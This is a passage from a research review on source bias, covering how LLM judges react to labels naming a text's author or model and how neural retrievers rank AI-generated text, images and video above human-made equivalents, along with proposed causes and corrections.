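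Because the original labels also named a famous author, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the two other pairs of labels. They report "comparable magnitudes". The AI label still counted against a text, even when the label mentioned an award. But the shift fell from 34.3 points to 23.1 with neutral labels, so about a third of the original effect may have come from the prestige of Queneau's name or from the mention of GPT-4. People judged only the original labels, so we don't know whether models would still react 2.5 times as strongly as people if both saw neutral ones.

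All 13 models shifted toward text labeled as human-written, and each shifted more than people did on average. This agreement across models is stronger evidence than the 3,488 verdicts, because many of those are repeated answers by the same model to the same pair.

In the blind condition, the models chose the AI passage 5.9 points less often than people did, so the excess preference is negative, unlike in most of the comparisons of product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries. Queneau's inventive pastiches may be harder to beat than a seller's prose, or asking about style may lead to different choices than asking what to buy.

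### Favoring the prose and penalizing the label

In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin had 14 models each write all 30 versions, then had every model judge every AI version against Queneau's. The true labels named the model that had written the text. In 17,596 judgments, the models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time when they weren't told who had written it, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with false ones, a difference of 25.8 points between true and false labels.

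The science fiction exercise from the first experiment is a more striking example. Queneau's version has a flying saucer, a Martian and untranslatable alien words, while GPT-4 mostly replaced the bus with a shuttle and the overcoat with a "space jacket". When the models weren't told who wrote each version, they chose GPT-4's in 30 of 38 trials (79%), almost 30 points above the human baseline, which was an even split. When they were correctly told who wrote each one, they chose GPT-4's in only 18 of 39 (46%). The human baseline for this style comes from only 30 people, so the exact gap between models and people is uncertain.

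A preference for the words and a preference for the label can both affect the same choice, so these results don't conflict. If the labels shift choices by about the same amount in either direction, the average of the two labelled conditions should be close to the blind result. In the second experiment the average is 52.8%, close to the blind rate of 54.5%. A study that uses only true labels could therefore suggest that models dislike AI prose when they have a slight preference for it, and a blind study would not detect the penalty from the AI label.

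The text still decided most individual verdicts. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of judgments in which the same model saw the same two passages under true and then false labels. The model chose the same passage both times in about two thirds of the pairs and switched in 32.5%. Given the overall shift of 25.8 points, it must have followed the human label in about 29% of the pairs and the AI label in about 3%.

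### How the explanations change with the labels

The models also had to give a short reason for each choice, and these reasons often reversed when the labels were false. In the Cockney exercise, Wright's translation uses heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's relies on words such as "bloke" and "geezer". With true labels, models praised Wright's spelling for its commitment to the accent and chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials. With false labels, they called the same spelling "caricatured" or "nearly incomprehensible" and chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39. People's choices shifted by only 11.6 points on this exercise.

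Labels affected choices between lipograms, even though anyone can check whether a text avoids a particular letter, in this case *e*. Wright's version follows the rule, but GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of trials when it was labeled correctly and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written. One model praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often under the false label, in 18% of trials compared with 39% under the true one. This comparison rests on only 31 to 38 choices per condition, but it suggests that people checked the rule while the models relied more on the label.

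To see how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin had three other models code the explanations with the labels hidden, after two researchers had tested the coding scheme on a sample. When both of a model's explanations discussed whether the passages obeyed a formal rule, the argument reversed in 30% of cases, compared with 9% when both discussed clarity. The reversals show that an LLM judge can give a plausible literary reason for a choice that depended on the label, and an editor who read only one of the explanations couldn't tell. They don't show how the models reached their verdicts, because the models wrote the explanations after choosing.

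### Scoring one story at a time

The Queneau experiments showed the labels side by side, which may have given the contrast between human and machine extra weight. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) avoided this by having models assess one story at a time. ChatGPT 4 wrote three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl, and the researchers presented each story as the work of a human, an AI or both together.

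Four models (ChatGPT 4, Gemini 2, Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3) filled in a questionnaire 100 times for each story and label, 3,600 in total. They rated how beautiful, boring, amusing and inclusive the story was, and whether it could win a literary prize. The models consistently gave the same stories better ratings when the label named a human author or a human–AI team than when it named an AI alone.

The penalty therefore doesn't require a human text to compare with. A story supposedly written by a human and AI together could also receive better ratings than one attributed to AI alone, which suggests that the penalty comes less from the use of AI than from the absence of a human author. The experiment had no unlabeled version, so it can't show how far the human label raised the ratings or the AI label lowered them. The evidence also comes from only three stories and four models, and repeated answers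 from each model don't widen that sample.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gives higher scores to work it believes to be its own. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly picked the 20 story ingredients they considered most useful for a single story. They all picked from the same 200 one-sentence ingredients, so no judge could recognize its own wording. The models still had different tastes, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

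When the judges weren't told which model had made each selection, they showed no general preference for their own, after Chae and colleagues accounted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. To test the effect of labels, the researchers formed 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had rated about equally. Some selections appeared in more than one pair. The judge then scored each selection twice from 1 to 7, once when it was described as "your own selection" and once when it was described as the work of "another language model".

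On average, the "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The selection's true source had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the labels affected their scores in different ways. The table compares four judges' scores under each label with their blind scores. The last row, calculated from the published results, is the average of all ten judges.

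| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Average of all ten | +0.15 | −0.28 |

About two thirds of the average difference came from models giving lower scores to work they were told was an outsider's, and one third from giving higher scores to work they were told was their own. The pattern for Llama 4 Maverick means little because the model gave almost every selection a similar score even without labels.

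The effect was much smaller on more realistic material. The same ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so it doesn't simply make a judge more generous. In the medical test described earlier, naming the writers slightly weakened the judges' preference for their own answers, so a label's effect seems to depend on the task or the wording.

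### Where the label effect might come from

People also mark down work that they believe a machine made. Haverals and Martin cite such findings for journalism, paintings and music, and suggest that models learned the same attitude from human writing, where mentions of AI often come with criticism. That would explain why many models from different companies shift in the same direction as people. Why models shift further than people is less clear. Haverals and Martin suggest that a later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer, teaches models to defer to humans. Neither they nor Rospocher and colleagues tested this explanation, but comparing the label effect in the same model before and after this later training would do so.

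A model may also rely on the label when the text is hard to judge. Language models are poor at tasks involving individual letters, which could explain why they relied on the label for the lipogram. People also seem to use labels as a shortcut, since they took about 90 seconds to decide with labels and 116 without. But the science fiction result fits this explanation less well. The models largely agreed about those passages without labels, which suggests that the choice wasn't difficult for them, yet the true labels still changed many of their verdicts.

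A general dislike of AI can't explain the results for "own" and "other" labels, because both labels describe the work of a language model. The lower scores for "another language model" might be the same penalty that appears in the literary tests, but the judges did not apply it to work labeled as their own. Chae and colleagues cite a test by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and "Gemini" lowered them. The label effect therefore probably combines responses to AI in general, to the judge's own work and to particular brands.

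Including any label in a prompt may also suggest that the information matters, so a model that is told who wrote a passage may infer that authorship should count. Researchers could measure how much of the effect comes from this by adding an irrelevant label, such as the day each text arrived.

### With and without disclosure

For these texts, the penalty on AI writing seems to depend mostly on whether the model is told who wrote them. In the first Queneau experiment, the AI passage won 49.4% of choices when judged blind and 29.8% when truthfully labelled. If models recognized and penalized machine prose on their own, the two figures would be similar.

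This gives writers a reason to hide their use of AI. In the second experiment, true labels reduced the AI passage's share of wins by about 15 points compared with no labels. Falsely labelling it as human-written appears to add 11 points over no label, but in those trials Queneau's passage was also falsely labelled as AI-written. Contest entrants can't change their competitors' labels, so lying would probably gain them less. None of the trials tested this by labelling only one passage.

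If authorship is not supposed to count, the simplest protection is to remove information about it before a model judges a text. This would also prevent favoritism toward text labelled as the judge's own, which could matter when a model reviews its own drafts. It would not remove any preference the model has for the prose itself, and a contest reserved for human writers would still need to check authorship separately.

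The three studies tested literary pastiches, children's stories, lists of story ingredients and research proposals, but only the labels on the pastiches and children's stories contrasted human with AI authorship. None of the studies labelled product descriptions or resumes, for which the blind tests found some of the largest preferences for AI text. Readers often value literature as the expression of a person's experience, but few expect that from a product description. The penalty for an AI label could therefore be much weaker for product descriptions, and there is no basis yet for assuming that disclosure would cancel the preference for AI-written ones.

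## Tests of search engines and document retrieval

In the experiments described so far, a language model reads the options and answers a question about them. A search engine instead scores each document separately and lists the highest-scoring documents first, so the order in which it receives them can't influence the scores. In the tests below, it also gets no label naming the author. If AI text still ranks above human text of equal relevance, researchers call this source bias.

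### From a query to a score

Older search methods such as BM25 match words, so a passage scores higher when it contains more of the query's words, especially rare ones. A neural retriever converts the query and the passage into two lists of numbers, often 768 each, that represent their meaning. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

score = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

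If the query and each passage are represented by two numbers, a query of (0.8, 0.6) and a passage of (0.9, 0.3) have a score of 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90. A passage of (0.6, 0.5) ranks lower because its score is 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78.

The network that produces these numbers usually starts as a language model such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. Many retrievers then go through relevance training, in which developers pair queries with passages that answer them and adjust the network until those passages score higher than others. The usual dataset is MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with search queries.

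### The original finding

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a search index contains both human and AI text. They paired each passage in two existing collections with an AI rewrite. The collections were SciFact, with 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers, and NQ320K, with 109,739 passages from Wikipedia. Llama 2 rewrote both collections with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". ChatGPT rewrote only SciFact because of the cost. The researchers reused each original's relevance labels for its rewrite instead of judging the rewrite by hand, since both should answer the same queries.

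The retrievers did about equally well when they searched the human and AI collections separately. The share of queries with a relevant passage in first place differed by 0.8 to 3.7 points, and neither collection had a consistent lead. But when Dai and colleagues put both versions in one index, neural retrievers tended to rank the AI version above its original. Neural re-rankers, slower models that reorder the best results, did so even more strongly. Word-matching methods do not consistently favor the AI version, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

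The size of the bias is usually given as a relative difference in ranking quality. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) measures how well a search ranks relevant documents, with more credit for those near the top. Researchers calculate it twice for the same mixed list, once counting only the human passages as relevant and once only the AI passages. The relative difference is then

100 × (NDCG of human text − NDCG of AI text) ÷ average of the two

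This measure runs from +200, when only human passages succeed, to −200, when only AI passages do. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) prints the formula with the sum in place of the average, which would halve every value, but its reported figures fit the version with the average.

These percentages make the preferences look larger than they are. If only the first result counts, the AI share of all relevant first results is 50% minus a quarter of the relative difference. A value of −47 means that the AI version came first in about 62% of the searches whose first result was relevant. The table gives Xion and Nejdl's values for four retrievers. They reproduced the original results for three and copied those for BERM. The shares are calculated from these values.

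| Retriever | SciFact | AI share | NQ320K | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −47.0 | 62% | −26.9 | 57% |
| BERM | −37.0 | 59% | −51.8 | 63% |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | 61% | −7.1 | 52% |
| Contriever | −25.5 | 56% | −22.6 | 56% |

All eight values show a bias toward AI text, but the AI share of 52% to 63% is far below that in the product description test, where models chose GPT-4's text 89% of the time. The bias also matters less to users who read beyond the first result. ANCE's value on SciFact shrinks from −47.0 for the first result to −17.3 for the top three, probably because both versions of a passage often appear among the three.

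Unlike the product experiment, these tests have no human baseline. Researchers assume that an unbiased retriever would rank each version first in half of cases, because both contain the same information. That is a fair standard for relevance, but a rewrite may also be clearer, and a reader could reasonably prefer the clearer of two equally relevant passages.

### Low perplexity as the cause

Dai's team had noticed that the AI rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this causes the bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at six settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, and ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 in all three collections. However, this correlation compares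 averages for a few temperatures, so it shows that the pattern is regular but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Small changes in meaning could also have affected the scores. Wang and colleagues therefore used a two-stage regression, a method economists use to estimate causes when they can't run a clean experiment. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity only from whether a person or a model wrote it. The second stage estimates how the relevance score changes with this predicted perplexity. Because there are only two kinds of author, the two stages amount to one division:

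effect of perplexity = (average score of AI text − average score of human text) ÷ (average perplexity of AI text − average perplexity of human text)

If AI passages score 2 points higher and their perplexity is 10 lower, the effect is 2 ÷ (−10) = −0.2, so each additional unit of perplexity lowers the score by 0.2 points.

The effect was significantly negative in ten of the 18 combinations of retriever and collection. This result was most common for general web search (five of six retrievers) and least common for scientific papers (one of six). On a collection about COVID-19, the estimates for ANCE and RoBERTa were slightly positive, although both retrievers clearly favored AI text there.

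Wang and colleagues assume that authorship affects the score only through perplexity, and the method works only if this is true. If AI rewrites also state the main point earlier and retrievers reward this, the division would attribute that advantage to perplexity too, because it only converts the gap between AI and human scores into units of perplexity. The regression is therefore weaker evidence of a cause than its name suggests. The temperature test is more informative because it varies predictability within AI text.

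Wang's team also offer a mathematical reason why retrievers might reward predictable text. Let *L*₁ be the error a network makes when it fills in a passage's words, *L*₂ the negative of the passage's relevance score, and *d* the numbers that represent the passage. They show that, under certain conditions,

∂*L*₂/∂*d* = *K* ⊙ ∂*L*₁/∂*d*

where *K* contains only positive numbers and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Any small change to one of the passage's numbers that makes its words easier to predict then also raises its relevance score. A network that learned to predict words before it learned to search would carry the first skill into the second.

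The proof assumes that the vectors for a query and its relevant passage point in the same direction, and that relevance training leaves the network's link between words and numbers intact. It also replaces one nonlinear step with a linear one. The proof implies that retrievers with a better grasp of language should search better but show more source bias. The prediction about search quality held for all the retrievers compared except Contriever.

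### Correcting for perplexity

If the estimate is right, a search engine can subtract the effect from each score:

corrected score = original score − effect × perplexity

Suppose each point of perplexity lowers a passage's score by 0.5. Removing this effect raises an AI passage with a score of 50 and a perplexity of 8 to 54. It raises the human original, with a score of 49 and a perplexity of 12, to 55, so the human passage moves ahead. The retriever needs no new training, and 128 example passages with their AI rewrites are enough to estimate the effect.

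Wang and colleagues tried the correction on six retrievers and three collections, measuring the top three results. All 18 values moved toward human text.

| Retriever and collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TAS-B, COVID-19 research | −73.4 | −37.4 |
| RoBERTa, web search | −36.3 | +4.5 |
| ANCE, web search | −21.0 | +35.0 |
| BERT, scientific papers | −2.9 | +29.2 |

In five of the 18 cases, including the last two in the table, the correction created a preference for human text that was larger than the original bias. Search quality usually fell by less than two points, but BERT's fell by almost eight points on the COVID-19 collection.

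The correction also worked on text by models other than the one used to estimate it, but again it often overshot. On SciFact abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), RoBERTa's value moved from −35.4 to +14.1. Some retrievers had little bias to correct. For example, coCondenser slightly favored the human abstracts over GPT-4's rewrites before correction.

An operator can choose a weaker correction, but the method still relies on perplexity, which is only a rough proxy for whether a person wrote a passage. An operator who uses it to protect human authors will also raise garbled or eccentric text in the rankings and lower plain writing by people.

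### What relevance training changes

Xion and Nejdl noticed that all the retrievers in the original study had already had relevance training on MS MARCO, so the bias could have come from that training instead of from neural retrieval itself. They tested four retrievers that had so far learned only from unlabeled or automatically generated examples, and then trained them in several ways. The table gives the relative difference for the first result on NQ320K. Each training run started from the untrained version in the first column, where "untrained" means without relevance training.

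| Retriever | Untrained | Trained on human NQ320K | Trained on AI NQ320K | Trained on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | +51.0 | +43.7 | −5.7 | −17.2 |
| Contriever | +17.7 | +96.4 | −49.7 | −22.6 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −95.6 | +46.4 | +16.1 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (All) | −91.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 | −5.3 |

The untrained retrievers did not all favor the same kind of text. E5 even differed between collections, favoring human text on NQ320K but strongly favoring AI text on SciFact, with a value of −117.2.

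The study's clearest comparison is between training on human text and training on AI text. The passages have nearly the same meaning and the training settings are identical, so mainly the wording differs. Contriever scored +96.4 (favoring human text) after training on the human passages and −49.7 (favoring AI text) after training on the AI ones. When its first result was correct, that result was an AI passage 26% of the time after the human training and 62% after the AI training. All four retrievers, on both NQ320K and SciFact, scored further toward AI text after training on AI text than after training on human text.

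Training on AI text sometimes reduced a retriever's preference for it. Both AugTriever versions began with a very strong preference for AI passages on NQ320K and lost nearly all of it or reversed it after training on AI passages. One effect of training is to remove extreme preferences of any kind.

The same caution applies to the claim that training on MS MARCO "consistently shifts" rankings toward AI text. After this training, seven of the eight values favored AI text, but only five had moved toward it. Some of the retrievers also worked poorly after training. One AugTriever version put a relevant SciFact passage first for 138 of 300 queries before training but only 29 afterward, so its value of −75.9 is based on 20 AI passages and 9 human ones. Contriever's results are more convincing because Xion and Nejdl used its published MS MARCO version, which still searches well. Its value went from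 +19.9 to −25.5 on SciFact and from +17.7 to −22.6 on NQ320K.

They also tested the perplexity theory by measuring predictability with the retrievers themselves. They attached BERT's word-predicting component to each retriever, used it to measure how predictable both versions of a passage were, and counted how often the more predictable version also had the higher relevance score. The rate was near 50% throughout (46% for the MS MARCO version of Contriever on SciFact), so perplexity did not predict individual choices. But the component was built for BERT before relevance training changed the network, so its measurements may be unreliable. A retriever that slightly favored predictable text on average would also score only a little above 50%.

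### Surface features as a shortcut

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for how MS MARCO could teach a retriever to favor AI text, even though its passages predate modern AI writing tools. The passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are on average more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer, more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to use these features as a shortcut for relevance will also give AI text higher scores.

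The shortcut follows from how relevance training works. Roughly, the network learns to score a passage by how much more likely it is to appear among the relevant examples than among the others. Suppose that 60% of the relevant passages are fluent but only 40% of the others are. Fluency alone then adds log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.4 to a passage's score, even if the passage has nothing to do with the query. The total score becomes approximately

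score ≈ match in meaning + bonus for surface features

In a choice between two passages with the same meaning, only the bonus can decide.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. They compared the shares of the top five places that went to human and AI text, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers built around relevance training favored AI text on all 14 collections, though the difference was not always statistically significant. In most of these 70 combinations, AI text took 51% to 60% of the weighted places, and the highest share was 67%.

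Results for the other retrievers were mixed. Among general-purpose models, which developers train for several tasks besides search, GTE favored AI text on 13 of 14 collections, while BCE favored human text on 12. On a collection of climate change claims, BCE gave AI text only about 18% of the weighted top places. Source bias therefore depends heavily on which retriever a search engine uses.

Training three of the untrained retrievers on MS MARCO moved 34 of 42 preference values toward AI text, and 38 of the 42 were in favor of AI text afterward. The eight that didn't move toward AI text had all favored it at the start, and training mostly weakened that preference. This fits the pattern in Xion and Nejdl's data. Relevance training seems to give retrievers a similar, mild preference for AI text, even when their starting preferences are very different.

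Predictability and word choice explain only a little of this. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score ranged from −0.033 to −0.021, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The correlations with rare words were even weaker. That could also be why Xion and Nejdl found so little agreement between perplexity and individual rankings. If the shortcut theory is right, retrievers must rely mostly on features that neither team measured directly.

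To look for such features, Huang and colleagues compared two directions in the space where passages are represented as vectors. One leads from passages that don't answer a query to those that do, and the other from human originals to AI rewrites. If the directions were unrelated, the cosine between them would be close to zero and, in 768 dimensions, would rarely exceed about 0.11 by chance. The measured cosines exceeded this in every collection. The alignment was also stronger than in a baseline that randomly reversed individual human-to-AI differences.

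### Two ways to weaken the shortcut

The theory predicts that the bias will shrink if the irrelevant training examples are as well written as the relevant ones. Huang's team trained BERT on MS MARCO three times, changing only the irrelevant examples. The first version used passages that answered other queries. The second, which is the standard version, also included a "hard" example for each query, a passage that resembles an answer but isn't marked as one. The third used only the hard examples.

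| Irrelevant examples | Average difference | AI share of top places |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to other queries | −0.023 | 51% |
| Both kinds | −0.097 | 55% |
| Hard examples only | −0.109 | 55% |

The bias almost disappeared in the first version, as predicted, but that version was also worse at search than the others. Hard examples teach a retriever to make finer distinctions, so the change in bias could partly reflect how difficult the training was. Huang and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of relevance training, which they describe as a plausible contributor, not the only cause.

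Their other remedy changes the stored passages instead of the training. If *n* is the average direction from human text to AI text, with length 1, and *v* represents a passage, then

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *n*) *n*

removes the part of *v* that lies along that direction. They estimated *n* from 1,100 pairs in other collections, so the method never saw the collection on which they tested it. Across five collections, the average bias fell to 10% of its original size for ANCE and to between 48% and 67% for four other retrievers. It also fell in 23 of 25 cases when a newer model, Qwen3-32B, had written the AI text.

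Unlike the perplexity correction, this one gives garbled text no special advantage, unless the text happens to lie on the human side of *n*. It supports the theory less strongly than the training experiment does, because removing the difference between AI and human text should reduce a preference between them whatever its cause.

### A negative result

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) of Google DeepMind tested for source bias in an LLM judge that rates the relevance of search results. Such judges help developers decide which search system is better. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated the originals and rewrites on a four-point scale. It rated the rewrites no higher than the originals, and slightly more of the rewrites received ratings at the lower end.

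They also took search results that people had ranked perfectly and replaced each passage with its rewrite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's score for the ranking went from 0.883 to 0.868 for one set of queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 for the other. Neither change was significant. RankT5, a re-ranker with relevance training, gave most passages nearly the same score before and after rewriting, and the few changes were split evenly between increases and decreases.

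The RankT5 result fits poorly with the theory that relevance training creates the bias, and with Dai's finding that re-rankers are more biased than retrievers. But small changes in score can still matter in a mixed index, where a passage and its rewrite compete directly and the slightest difference decides which comes first. Gemini's ratings are even less sensitive, because a mild preference would rarely lift a passage from one of four grades to the next. Balog and colleagues call the study preliminary and limit the finding to this combination of writer and judge. The study is good evidence against a large bias in how one model grades relevance, but it can't rule out a bias as mild as the one found in retrievers.

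In the same experiments, however, the judges favored results that other language models had ranked, even though people had written all the passages. For one set of queries, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 based on human ratings, and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the order reversed, and the perfect ranking scored 0.864 and Flash's 0.947. Ranking and judging are almost the same task, so two language models may agree on what is relevant and make the same mistakes. A company that used such a judge to choose its search system could end up with one that the judge rates higher than its users would.

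### Models that answer from documents

In many AI assistants, a retriever finds passages and a language model reads them to write an answer. A bias in the retriever affects the answer even if the language model has none, because the model can use only the passages it receives.

The test by Tan and colleagues (2024), described earlier, concerns the second step. It used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. Tan's measure is higher when a model leans more strongly toward the AI passage over the retrieved one. Żatuchin calculates that it averaged 0.60 when the model had written the AI passage itself, 0.56 when the other model in its family had written it, and 0.39 when a model from the other family had. The smaller Llama model preferred the larger one's passages to its own.

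The gap between families is therefore much larger than the gap between a model and its closest relative. The estimates are very uncertain because the test covered only four models, and the 95% interval for the own-model premium runs from 0.1 to 29.6 points. A model may also favor a passage written from memory because of the facts it contains, and related models probably remember many of the same facts.

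Researchers could separate content from wording by having each model rewrite the retrieved passage instead of writing from memory. A preference for its own rewrite would then have to come mostly from the wording. In 2025, a separate team, also named Chen and colleagues, reported no self-preference in fact-centered answering. Their result fits the idea that when a model needs to find a fact, a passage's claims influence it more than the wording does.

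AI answer engines may favor pages for reasons that have little to do with authorship. The rules that Wu and colleagues derived for Gemini, GPT and Claude describe features of web content that human-written pages can also have. These rules would favor AI text only if AI pages met them more often than human pages do. Researchers could check this by counting how many rules human pages and their AI rewrites satisfy.

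## Tests with AI-generated images and video

Neural retrievers can also search for pictures. In the most common design, a text encoder converts the query into a list of numbers, and an image encoder converts each picture into a list of the same length. Developers train both encoders on captioned photographs until each caption scores higher with its own photograph than with others. To search, the retriever compares the query's list with each picture's list, as it does with documents. Other systems use a fusion encoder, which processes the caption and the picture together.

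A picture generated from a caption may match that caption too well. A photograph of a dog on a beach may also show a parked car and someone's towel, while a generator that received only the words "a dog on a beach" has less reason to add them. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) gives an approximate formula for how such extra detail affects CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders:

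score ≈ *S* ÷ √(*T* × (*S* + *E*))

*T* is the information in the caption, *S* is the information that the caption and picture share, and *E* is everything else in the picture. If *T* is 10 and *S* is 8, raising *E* from 8 to 24 lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.45, even though the picture and caption still share the same amount of information. A retriever could therefore favor generated pictures because they contain less information beyond what is in the caption.

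### Photographs and their generated counterparts

In studies of text search, a model rewrote each passage, but image generators are poor at redrawing a photograph without changing its content. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) therefore generated images from captions. They used Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two collections with five captions per photograph. GPT-3.5 merged the five captions, Stable Diffusion generated several images from the merged caption, and a CLIP model selected the one most similar to the photograph. With images made from a single caption, one retriever's search quality differed by 10.8 points between the real and generated collections. The full procedure reduced this difference to 1.4 points.

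Five people also judged which picture fitted the caption better. For Flickr30k, they chose the photograph in 46% of cases and the generated picture in 14%, and called the rest equal. The results for MSCOCO were similar. If ties count as half a win for each side, the generated picture wins about a third of the time. People may have preferred the photographs because the captions originally described them.

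Six retrievers then searched collections containing both kinds of picture. The table gives the relative difference for the first result; a negative value means AI pictures rank higher. The AI share of relevant first results is calculated from this difference, as it was for text.

| Retriever | Flickr30k | AI share | MSCOCO | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | −148.9 | 87% | −72.8 | 68% |
| NAAF | −23.6 | 56% | −1.1 | 50% |
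| VSE | −17.8 | 54% | −13.5 | 53% |
| ALIGN | −14.6 | 54% | −12.4 | 53% |
| ViLT | −13.4 | 53% | −11.5 | 53% |
| BEIT-3 | −0.7 | 50% | +0.6 | 50% |

FLAVA's preference is extreme, even though it searched the two Flickr30k collections about equally well when each was searched separately. The other five retrievers show either no bias or a bias about as mild as in text search. All six models predate 2023, so newer encoders may behave differently.

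An even split may not be the right standard, however. If people's judgments are the baseline, an unbiased retriever should rank the photograph first about two times in three, so even BEIT-3 favors generated pictures more than people do. The comparison is rough because people judged every pair they saw, while the retrievers' shares cover only searches whose first result was relevant.

Xu and colleagues also trained VSE on versions of Flickr30k in which AI pictures replaced some of the photographs. The more photographs they replaced, the more strongly VSE favored AI pictures and the worse it became at finding real ones. They warn of a vicious cycle in which a biased search engine puts more AI pictures into future training data. However, they set the share of AI pictures themselves, so the experiment did not test how search affects later training data.

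### The proposed cause in the image encoder

To find the cause, Xu and colleagues first trained a version of VSE with less bias. Whenever a generated picture scored higher than its photograph, the training could penalize the difference:

difference = score of generated picture − score of photograph

Applying the penalty to half of these cases almost removed the bias, changing the value for the first result on Flickr30k from −10.4 to −1.4. Applying it to all of them overcorrected, raising the value to +129, which means generated pictures made up only about 18% of relevant first results.

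The researchers then subtracted each generated picture's original vector from its vector in the corrected model. These differences were similar even for pictures of very different things. When they added the reverse of this difference to the photographs' vectors in the original model, the value moved from −10.4 to +17.9, so the photographs ranked higher. They conclude that generated pictures cause the encoder to embed extra information that people can't see but that raises the relevance score, and they compare this information to a watermark.

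The experiment supports a common direction in the encoder's numbers, but it doesn't identify what in the pictures produces it. The corrected model had learned to lower the scores of generated pictures, so reversing the correction should raise scores whatever the cause. One possible cause is a hidden signal from the generator. The CLIP formula suggests nearly the opposite, that generated pictures score higher because they contain less unrelated detail. Researchers could compare these explanations by removing everything from the photographs that the captions don't mention. If generated pictures then no longer scored higher, a hidden signal wouldn't be needed to explain the original gap.

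### Single frames and motion in video search

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025) had a harder time matching the content in *Generative Ghost* because video generators often produced clips of uneven quality. The researchers started from MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 videos with 20 captions each, and had GPT-4 merge each video's captions. The video generators CogVideoX and OpenSora produced 13,000 clips, 9,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. Some test clips came from text alone, while for others OpenSora also received a frame or the first half of the real video.

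CLIP, rather than human viewers, measured how similar the real and generated clips were, so there is no human baseline. The generated clips were often easier to find even without competition from real ones. The retriever ALPRO put the right real video first for 24% of queries, but the right OpenSora clip, generated from text alone, first for 37%. To correct for this, Gao and colleagues calculated the difference that would result if a mixed list simply alternated between the two separate rankings. They subtracted it from the actual difference:

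corrected bias = actual difference − expected difference

For these OpenSora clips, ALPRO's value for the first result shrank from −77.6 to −35.4, so more than half of its apparent bias could come from how easily each kind of clip was found on its own.

After the correction, generated clips still had the advantage in first place in nine of twelve combinations of retriever and test set. In the other three, InternVideo, the best of the three retrievers at finding real videos, favored real clips over OpenSora's. But the average rank of all relevant clips favored real video in eight of the twelve combinations. The "clear preference" for AI video that Gao and colleagues report fits the first-place results much better than the average ranks.

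They then tried to separate the effect of the frames' appearance from the effect of motion. In one test they shuffled the frames, and in another they gave the retriever only one frame. The table shows the share of correct first results that were AI-generated for OpenSora's text-only clips, calculated from the published scores without the correction.

| Retriever | Original clips | All clips shuffled | Only AI clips shuffled | One frame |
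|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPRO | 69% | 73% | 72% | 58% |
| Frozen in Time | 74% | 77% | 72% | 61% |
| InternVideo | 45% | 55% | 42% | 64% |

All three retrievers favored AI clips when given only one frame, so the bias doesn't require motion. For InternVideo, motion seems to help real clips. It ranked real clips first more often when given the whole video, but lost that preference when the frames were out of order.

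The other two retrievers favored AI clips more strongly when given several frames, but shuffling all the frames slightly increased the preference, so the correct frame order can't have caused it. The reason may be that a generated clip shows the captioned scene throughout, while a real video moves on to other things. This would also explain why ALPRO found real videos more easily from one frame (32% ranked first) than from the whole clip (24%).

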